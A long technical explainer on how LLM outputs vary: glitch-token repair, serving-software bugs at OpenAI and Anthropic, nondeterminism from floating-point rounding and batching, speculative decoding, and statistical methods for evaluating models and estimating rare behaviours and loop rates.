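The simplest repair would be to delete the rule that merges two pieces into the faulty token, so that the model reads the pieces instead. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two models and made them worse overall. In Qwen3.8-27B it repaired 40.7% of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and since normal tokens are far more numerous, the total number of faults rose. Normal tokens broke because longer tokens depend on the deleted merges. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, the model could no longer read "Infrastructure" as a single token.

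They therefore left the rules unchanged and changed only how the software passes a faulty token to the model. For each faulty token, their program lists other ways to write the same characters with normal tokens, tests the most promising, and stores the best. When the faulty token appears in a user's text, the software replaces it with the stored version. One model had taken "fortawesome" to be a game about building forts, but after the repair it correctly described an icon library.

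Averaged over ten open models, this worked better than three methods that alter the model's internal processing or parameters.

| Method | What it changes | Faulty tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | The network's activations as it reads the text | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Add-on parameters, active only for glitch tokens | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The pieces into which the text is split | 85.1% |

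The percentages depend on the test. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, used other models and different checks, and reported 86.9% for their own method and 50.1% for GlitchProber. Tang and colleagues counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary was faulty, compared with the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo usually confirmed. A model can miscount the letters of a token it has seen many times, so the larger figure doesn't measure the share of undertrained tokens.

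All four methods help a model read glitch tokens, so they would not stop it from writing a gambling phrase. To prevent that, the software that runs the model could set the logits of known junk tokens so low that no decoding rule can pick them. This needs no retraining, but a model that has failed to end its title would then have to write something else, and it could still spell out an advertisement from smaller tokens. 爱范儿 suspects that OpenAI now checks titles after the model writes them and rejects the bad ones, which would explain why a few still get through. OpenAI could remove the phrases from the vocabulary, but a model's parameters are tied to its vocabulary, so it would have to train a new model.

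## When the serving software changes the words, 2024 to 2026

A company runs its model with serving software, which computes the logits, applies the decoding rule and handles many users' requests at once. A fault in this software can put stray characters or nonsense into an answer, although nothing is wrong with the model itself. Even without a fault, the same parameters can give different answers in different programs, or in the same program when it is handling more requests.

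### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that offered to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to a change meant to improve the service. The change introduced a bug in the step that picks the numbers representing tokens, so the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". Tokens with neighbouring numbers are often unrelated, so a slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word.

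The cause was in the kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip (GPU). They gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the kernels miscalculated the probabilities or made a mistake in the draw. The company found the problem within minutes of announcing an investigation, and ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours later.

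### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three separate faults.

| Fault | Started | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
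| Wrong settings on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Errors in finding the most probable tokens | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

The first fault affected more requests after August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's coding tool go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

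The second fault produced the stray characters by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer in English might contain the Thai word "สวัสดี", which is an everyday greeting and not one of the undertrained tokens that cause glitches in other models.

The third fault began with a mismatch between number formats. Claude's software computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Part of the TPU works in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits to save time and left others at 16.

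A simplified example shows how this can make a token disappear. In the soup example, "hot" has a probability of 0.532, which bf16 stores as 0.53125. Suppose one step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.532. If the next step removes every token whose 16-bit probability is below that, it removes "hot".

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of 0, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast method that finds the most probable tokens without fully sorting them. This method should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and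 could drop the most probable token.

Removing a single token can change a text drastically. After "Once upon a", the example model from earlier gave "time" a probability of 0.92 and "midnight" 0.04. If "time" is removed, "midnight" rises to 0.50 and "spoon" to 0.05. A low temperature doesn't prevent this, since it only makes the most likely of the remaining tokens even more likely.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because benchmark scores were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single wrong token, so an answer could still be correct. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the top-k bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since switched to an exact search for the top tokens, even though it is slightly slower. It also added a test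 for unexpected characters and decided to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

### One model in six programs

People who run open models also depend on serving software, and its default settings can matter more than any bug. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open models in five popular programs and a standard reference program, using greedy decoding, one request at a time, on the same type of chip. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

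Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain this gap. The first was a repetition penalty of 1.1, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. DRY, another repetition penalty, has also lowered mathematics scores. The second was an extra token marking the start of a text, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Together, the gains exceed the gap, so the effects must overlap.

After Pape and colleagues corrected such settings, differences in rounding still raised some scores and lowered others. One of the larger shifts, 3.5 points on a science test, came from only seven of its 198 questions. Readers of a paper often can't check for such effects. Among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models and published no code, only 36% named the serving software.

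### Why temperature 0 still gives varying answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round the result of every addition, and the total then depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

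1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total. In the second, the 4s are added together first, and the resulting 8 is large enough to change it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example that occurs on ordinary computers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

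A model adds up thousands of products to compute each logit, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a chip that has two processors and must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With a single request, the chip splits the work to keep both processors busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor can take whole requests, so it adds the numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, our three-digit computer gets 1,010 when the request is processed alone and 1,000 when it is processed with three others.

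Thinking Machines showed that GPUs themselves are mostly not the reason answers vary. Many people had blamed them because they run thousands of calculations at once, which may finish in an unpredictable order. But multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the chip, software, number format and division of work between chips stay the same. A server would therefore repeat its answers if it received the same requests in the same groups, but users can't control what other people send.

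Such small errors change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) generated 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts with a small Qwen model. Running the prompts in groups of four, instead of one at a time, changed 104 of the answers. This and two other changes to the calculation produced 296 answers that differed from the original. In every case, the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart where the texts first differed. Only 11% of all positions had a gap that small. "Hot" and "cold" in the soup example are 0.5 apart, so noise of this size probably wouldn't have swapped them. But a long answer contains many near-ties, and after one token changes, the model is continuing a different text.

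Thinking Machines measured the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and most of the differences between the answers came later in the text.

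The changed wording usually has little effect on whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 GSM8K problems at three levels of server load. The solution text changed for 790 problems, but the final answer changed for only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Answers can also vary when the server handles one request at a time. Serving software usually saves its calculations for text it has already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation. Reusing them changes how many tokens it processes together, and so the order in which it adds numbers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse altered 37.4% of the tasks an AI agent carried out with Qwen2.5-7B in a 16-bit format, and 82.5% when the model's parameters were compressed to about four bits each. Near-ties were only slightly more common in the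 compressed model, so the increase came mainly from larger rounding differences. On mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable overall effect on accuracy.

### The price of repeatable answers

To fix this, Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which always add the numbers for a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. A common method divides a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 when it needs four processors, and into parts of other sizes when it needs more or fewer. The new kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens, with a shorter one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

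The fix made the software slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. Thinking Machines had not put much work into speed, and researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce the slowdown.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, argued that only some requests need exact repeatability, such as safety audits and software tests, so it shouldn't slow down the others. In SGLang, a widely used serving program, a single such request slowed the whole batch. With eleven requests running, output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer. Their system generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recalculates it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards everything after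 the last match and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatability go through this check, and output in the same test was 911 tokens a second.

Zhao and colleagues instead kept the batch the same size by filling empty places with dummy data, since most fast kernels add numbers in the same order for a given batch size. Their system produced 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used batch-invariant kernels throughout its V4 models, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of speed as minimal.

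In November, Xin and colleagues pointed out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises because the serving software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their program fixes the few values that determine this choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. It handled live requests faster than their version of Gond and colleagues' system, even when that system made only 2% of the answers repeatable. However, it has to be tuned to the kind of traffic. In the worst case, it processed long documents about four times slower with settings chosen for short chats than with settings chosen for documents.

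Repeatable calculation still allows random sampling, because a program can fix the random numbers too. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1 and reproduced every one exactly by starting from the same random seed. Gond and colleagues also argue that creative work benefits from randomness, but this is a weak objection to repeatable calculation, since someone who wants a different story can use a different seed. For commercial models that no longer accept a temperature setting, however, variation from rounding adds to the variation from ordinary sampling, and users can't separate the two.

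Rounding can do more damage during reinforcement learning. The serving software generates the answers, and separate training software then recalculates the probability of each token to update the model. If the two programs compute different probabilities, the update is slightly wrong for the model that generated the answers. Xin and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a training recipe already known to fail. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest ended at 8.5%, down from 29.2%. When both programs computed identical probabilities, the reward rose to 0.843. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse in their training run, but a standard correction for the mismatch also prevented it.

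### Speculative decoding

Serving software often speeds up generation with speculative decoding. A small, fast model called the drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The checking rule prevents the drafter's word biases from carrying over into the text.

Let p be the large model's probability for a token and q the drafter's. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets out the standard rule, the software accepts a proposed token with probability

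min(1, p/q)

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to

max(0, p − q)

Suppose the drafter completes "The soup was" with the probabilities in the second column.

| Token | Drafter, q | Large model, p | Proposed and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.700 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 |
| cold | 0.200 | 0.323 | 0.200 | 0.123 | 0.323 |
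| thin | 0.080 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| loud | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 |

The drafter proposes "hot" too often, so the software accepts it only 76% of the time. In the 16.8% of all draws that are rejected, the software instead samples from the tokens that the drafter proposes too rarely. The totals match the large model's distribution exactly, because min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) always equals p. This holds for any drafter, and a bad one only makes the process slower. With greedy decoding, the software accepts proposed tokens as long as they match the large model's most probable token.

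*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested the sampling version of speculative decoding by comparing about 9,200 of its tokens with as many from ordinary sampling. It found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared.

The exact guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but checking several tokens in one pass changes the order of addition, just as a larger batch does. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested Orthrus, a version of Qwen3-1.7B that drafts its own tokens and that its developers describe as strictly lossless. With greedy decoding on 1,190 prompts, its output was identical to the ordinary model's for 45% of prompts in bf16, 87% in a more precise 16-bit format and 100% in 32 bits. In bf16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched but only 11% of English poems, as one would expect if poems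 contain more near-ties. Koziev and colleagues found no systematic loss of quality on standard tests.

Programming errors can cause larger changes. The software has to keep both models' saved calculations synchronised, delete the parts that belong to rejected tokens, and stop at the right place. Khan and Kumar R describe an earlier study in which such mistakes corrupted the output when a server handled several requests at once. After the researchers fixed the errors, 95% of outputs matched ordinary decoding with eight requests at a time. They attributed the remaining mismatches to rounding.

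Some developers change the rule so that the software accepts more proposals. The output then no longer follows the large model's distribution, though it isn't necessarily worse. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 74.0% of a set of mathematics problems with the standard rule and 76.8% with one version of a rule based on min-p.

Harmless rounding and real faults can be hard to tell apart. *SpecPilot* (2026) notes that a test for identical text would reject correct software, while benchmark scores can miss a fault. For example, a program that checks the drafts with a less precise copy of the large model can change tokens that were far from a tied choice and still score well. The researchers therefore feed the same text to the new software and the standard version, and compare the two statistically at every token.

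## How to measure behaviour that varies from sample to sample

A single answer is weak evidence about a model, because one prompt can produce 80 different answers even at a temperature of 0. Most evaluations have still used one answer per question, often the greedy one for mathematics and code. Since 2024, more researchers have treated a score as an estimate and asked how often a model does something, instead of whether it did it once.

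### One greedy answer against many samples

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on seven benchmarks. They drew 16 to 128 answers per question at temperature 1, without truncation. The last column of the table gives the difference between the best and worst sampled runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Average of samples | Best minus worst |
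|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2-7B | 67.7 | 48.2 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | Llama 3 8B | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | Qwen2-7B | 23.7 | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 18.4 | 2.7 |

Greedy decoding scored higher on most benchmarks, and the gap was widest for code. On Arena-Hard, changing the decoding rule reversed the ranking of Qwen and Llama.

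One GSM8K problem shows that a single greedy answer can be misleading. A boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before each class he attends costs more than $10. Qwen2-7B gave the correct answer, 4, with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy reasoning was also wrong, because it calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes. Song and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a success for greedy decoding.

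### Error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions it could have asked. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from about 74% to 86%.

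The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this raised the standard error in Miller's example from 0.44 to 1.34. Error bars also don't account for systematic problems such as benchmark contamination.

Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions and part from chance in the answers. Let x be the model's probability of getting a particular question right. With K answers to each of n questions,

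variance of the score = ( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K ) / n

where E means the average over questions. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6. Going from one answer per question to four then halves the variance, but even endless repeats can't remove more than two thirds of it.

Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. Setting it to 0 removes the chance in each answer but can increase the variance between questions. Miller's example is a true/false test with one-token answers, where x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every x above one half into 1 and every other x into 0, which raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as with one sampled answer per question, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also shift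 the score. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% with sampling and 75% with greedy decoding.

It is better to compare two models by giving them the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so part of the noise cancels out. Many published rankings need this kind of check. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

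Repeated answers to one question don't count as answers to separate questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) mentions a 30-question mathematics test that the company Artificial Analysis runs ten times. At a score of 50%, treating the 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points. If the model gave the same answer to a question every time, the correct standard error would be 9.1 points.

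### How far scores and rankings move

Scores can vary noticeably between runs of coding agents, which use a model to edit files and run programs over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run could be luck.

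Temperature affected DeepSWE-preview much more than Devstral-2. In the simpler agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Testing only with greedy decoding (temperature 0) would have understated DeepSWE-preview's usual performance by about a third. In Song and colleagues' programming test, it would have overstated Qwen's.

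Average success can also conceal how consistent a model is. Two measures help, and both start from m runs of a task, of which c succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and researchers average the results over all tasks. In the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The model must therefore solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

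Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each setup 30 times to test how often chance reverses a ranking. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the better of two leading models won 88% of the comparisons between single runs. The better of two leading reasoning strategies won 77%, so running each strategy once would have given the wrong ranking or a tie almost a quarter of the time.

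Other tests show much less variation. *Jais 3* reports three runs of every benchmark, and almost 90% of its results varied by less than one point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks, including a 100-question benchmark whose standard deviation reached 4.2 points. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images and video, scores from three greedy runs had standard deviations below 0.5 points. The paper warns that this doesn't make the scores precise, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions, and rerunning the same questions can't measure that.

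In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) asked whether a model's design affects its sensitivity to temperature. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a sparse model, a small part of the network selects which parameters to use for each token, so random sampling might disturb a sparse model more. Grover tested three models on 240 arithmetic problems, with four runs at each temperature above 0.

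| Model | Design | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Sparse, base | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse, instruction-trained | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, instruction-trained | 11.7% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

Mixtral's results are good evidence that a sparse design doesn't have to make a model sensitive to temperature. Grover's further conclusion, that instruction training is what makes models stable, is less well supported. The experiment had no dense base model. OLMoE's greedy score comes from about 14 correct answers, so its standard error is 1.5 points, and the whole decline was only 2.0 points. The scoring also took the first whole number in each answer. OLMoE nearly always added other text, so a correct result later in its answer would have counted as wrong.

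### Behaviours too rare to sample

As with recited passages, the chance that n independent samples all miss a behaviour with a rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 samples miss it 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 samples

Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes far more samples than observing it once. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases seen, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 samples, that means 100,000 samples. At that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would produce the behaviour 10,000 times a day. Refusals can also vary between samples, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt.

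When the behaviour is one fixed piece of text, researchers can skip sampling and multiply the model's token probabilities, as Ansari did for random numbers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict what would happen with many more prompts than they had tested. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p of an unwanted output. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so they studied how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. They found that

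−ln( −ln p_max ) ≈ a + b ln n

where n is the number of prompts and a and b come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In other words, −ln p_max shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p_max has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more such steps give a forecast of about 1 in 460 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

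In tests on prompts seeking dangerous information, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and a forecast based on ten prompts can change a lot if one of those prompts changes.

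Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a different kind of randomness, in which the prompts are drawn at random and decoding is greedy. They asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Their target probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, which they measured by running about four billion prompts through each small model. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

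Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from an altered distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change by counting each prompt x that produces the output as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces the output, and q makes all such prompts 1,000 times as common. A thousand draws from q will then include about ten of them, each counting as a thousandth, and the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000.

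Importance sampling fails if the search never finds a prompt that produces the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the network's internal numbers and extrapolating it to rare cases. One version split these numbers into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them, which turned 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. All these results come from networks of one to four layers, prompts made of randomly drawn tokens, and single-token outputs.

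Newer work deals with whole answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of importance sampling that pushes a model towards unsafe answers by altering its internal numbers, then reweights the answers to match the original model's probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. Its program pauses while the model is writing and uses more of the remaining samples to continue the openings that seem most likely to lead to the rare behaviour. If it continues one opening in four copies, each copy counts a quarter as much, so the copying doesn't bias the estimate.

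### Loop rate in production

Loops are common enough to count directly, and they cost money because a looping answer runs until it reaches the token limit. A 2026 article on Hugging Face, which daily.dev summarises, recommends tracking the loop rate alongside speed and capacity. The article's figures match those in *DharmaOCR*, which counts an answer as a loop if it reaches the token limit and contains repeated text.

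*DharmaOCR* measured how much time loops add by having a model read three batches of scanned documents, up to 30 at a time, with greedy decoding. It then calculated how long each batch would have taken if the looping requests had lasted only as long as average ones. The batches would have taken 10%, 4% and 42% less time, so the article's headline figure of 42% is the worst of the three. In that batch, all the normal requests had finished nearly three minutes before the end, and the chip was working only on loops. A busy service would have had other requests to process during that time. But loops also slowed down the requests running beside them, which took 15% to 71% longer on average.

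The paper's own results don't support the summary's further suggestion that loops could make two models of similar quality differ tenfold in cost. Preference training against loops cut one model's loop rate from 1.61% to 0.20%, but its time per page fell only from 1.76 to 1.67 seconds. The test had 496 pages, so 0.20% is a single page, and the true loop rate after training could be between almost zero and about 1.1%.

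How often a model loops depends on the prompts as well as the model. Liquid AI reports that 10.2% of an early model's answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts looped, and that its training against loops cut this to 1.4%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models little or no direction and found long repetition in 1.9% of texts by DeepSeek models and 10.3% of texts by Qwen models. These figures don't show which models loop more in general, because each study used its own prompts and definition of looping.

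Reducing the loop rate can also damage a model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes preference training that lowered the share of looping or overlong answers from 11.9% to 7.7%. The model's score on 300 mathematics problems with greedy decoding fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and its answers became three times as long. Training the model on its own good answers before the preference training avoided the damage.

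Stopping loops early is a simpler way to save money. The detector in *EMO* (2026) starts checking once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, and ends the answer if the share of new tokens stays below a tenth of its earlier level for three stretches of 200 tokens. On the set used to calibrate it, the detector caught 97% of looping answers with no false alarms. It also made one mathematics benchmark run about 12 times as fast. However, stopping a loop doesn't supply the missing answer.

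### Finding the cause of an odd output

A rate shows how common a behaviour is, but finding its cause requires changing one thing at a time. The table lists six tests, which work best together because each can mislead on its own.

| Test | What the result would imply | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the temperature | If the oddity is constant at 0 and uncommon at 1, greedy decoding is amplifying a small preference. If it is common at both, training made it probable. | A higher temperature can break a loop without giving the model the step it never learned. |
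| Inspect token ranks | A top-ranked odd token points to the model. A very low-ranked one points to an unlucky draw or, if truncation should have removed it, a software fault. | An odd token makes similar ones more probable later, so only the place where the oddity starts is informative. |
| Compare training checkpoints | If the oddity appears after one stage, something in that stage probably caused it. | Stages differ in both data and method, and a second training run might turn out differently. |
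| Run the same weights on other software | If the oddity disappears, the serving software or its default settings caused it. | Rounding changes the wording even when nothing is wrong. |
| Search the training data | Many copies of a passage suggest memorisation. | A search can miss near copies, and a reward can promote a phrase that is rare in the data. |
| Compare prompts with and without the suspected trigger | A clear difference in rates shows that the trigger matters. | Any change of wording can shift the rate, and a habit can spread beyond its original trigger. |

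Comparing checkpoints requires some idea of how much training results vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters. Greedy scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4-point margin of error expected from a 1,000-question test. A difference between two checkpoints may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

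When two programs are compared, the useful evidence comes from the questions that only one of them answers correctly. Suppose there are 33 such questions, and the new program gets 20 wrong and 13 right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of a fault.

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), one fine-tuned model looped on all 27 artificial inputs it received but seldom on real documents. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the output format, since the artificial inputs closely resembled the training examples. This is plausible, but artificial and real documents can differ in many other ways. A stronger test would take one document and change one feature at a time.

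OpenAI's goblin audit compared answers with and without one personality's instructions and found a 78-fold difference, which is clear without a statistical test. Small differences require statistics and many more samples. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1%, a researcher needs about 2,300 answers to each prompt. It also helps to try several neutral rewordings of the prompt. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had models label business texts and found that choices such as the prompt's phrasing or the model used could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A suspected trigger should have a clearly larger effect than rewordings that leave it out.

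### The case for greedy tests, and what outsiders can't test

Greedy evaluation needs only one answer per question, while Potatmitis and colleagues' method needs 30, but a single sample at the model's normal temperature saves just as much compute. If new questions are available, one answer to each is also more efficient than several answers to fewer questions. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, one answer to each of 1,000 questions gives half the variance of four answers to each of 250. Repeats are useful when questions are scarce or when the aim is to measure consistency.

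Repeatability is the better argument for greedy decoding. A developer who changes one line of a program can rerun a set of prompts and investigate every answer that differs, especially if the serving software always adds numbers in the same order. Greedy tests are also right for a product that uses greedy decoding, but they are a poor guide to a chatbot that samples or to any model that loops at low temperatures.

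Outsiders often can't choose between the two. Several of the newest commercial models ignore or reject a temperature setting, and Potatmitis and colleagues note that most providers either offer no control over the random seed or don't guarantee the same result if the servers change. Without the weights and training data, outsiders also can't run the model on other software, compare its training stages or search what it learned from. They can still sample at the default settings, which most users get, and compare prompts. But the provider may update the model or its software partway through a test. Alternating prompts with and without the trigger, instead of sending them in two batches, keeps such an update from affecting only one kind of prompt.
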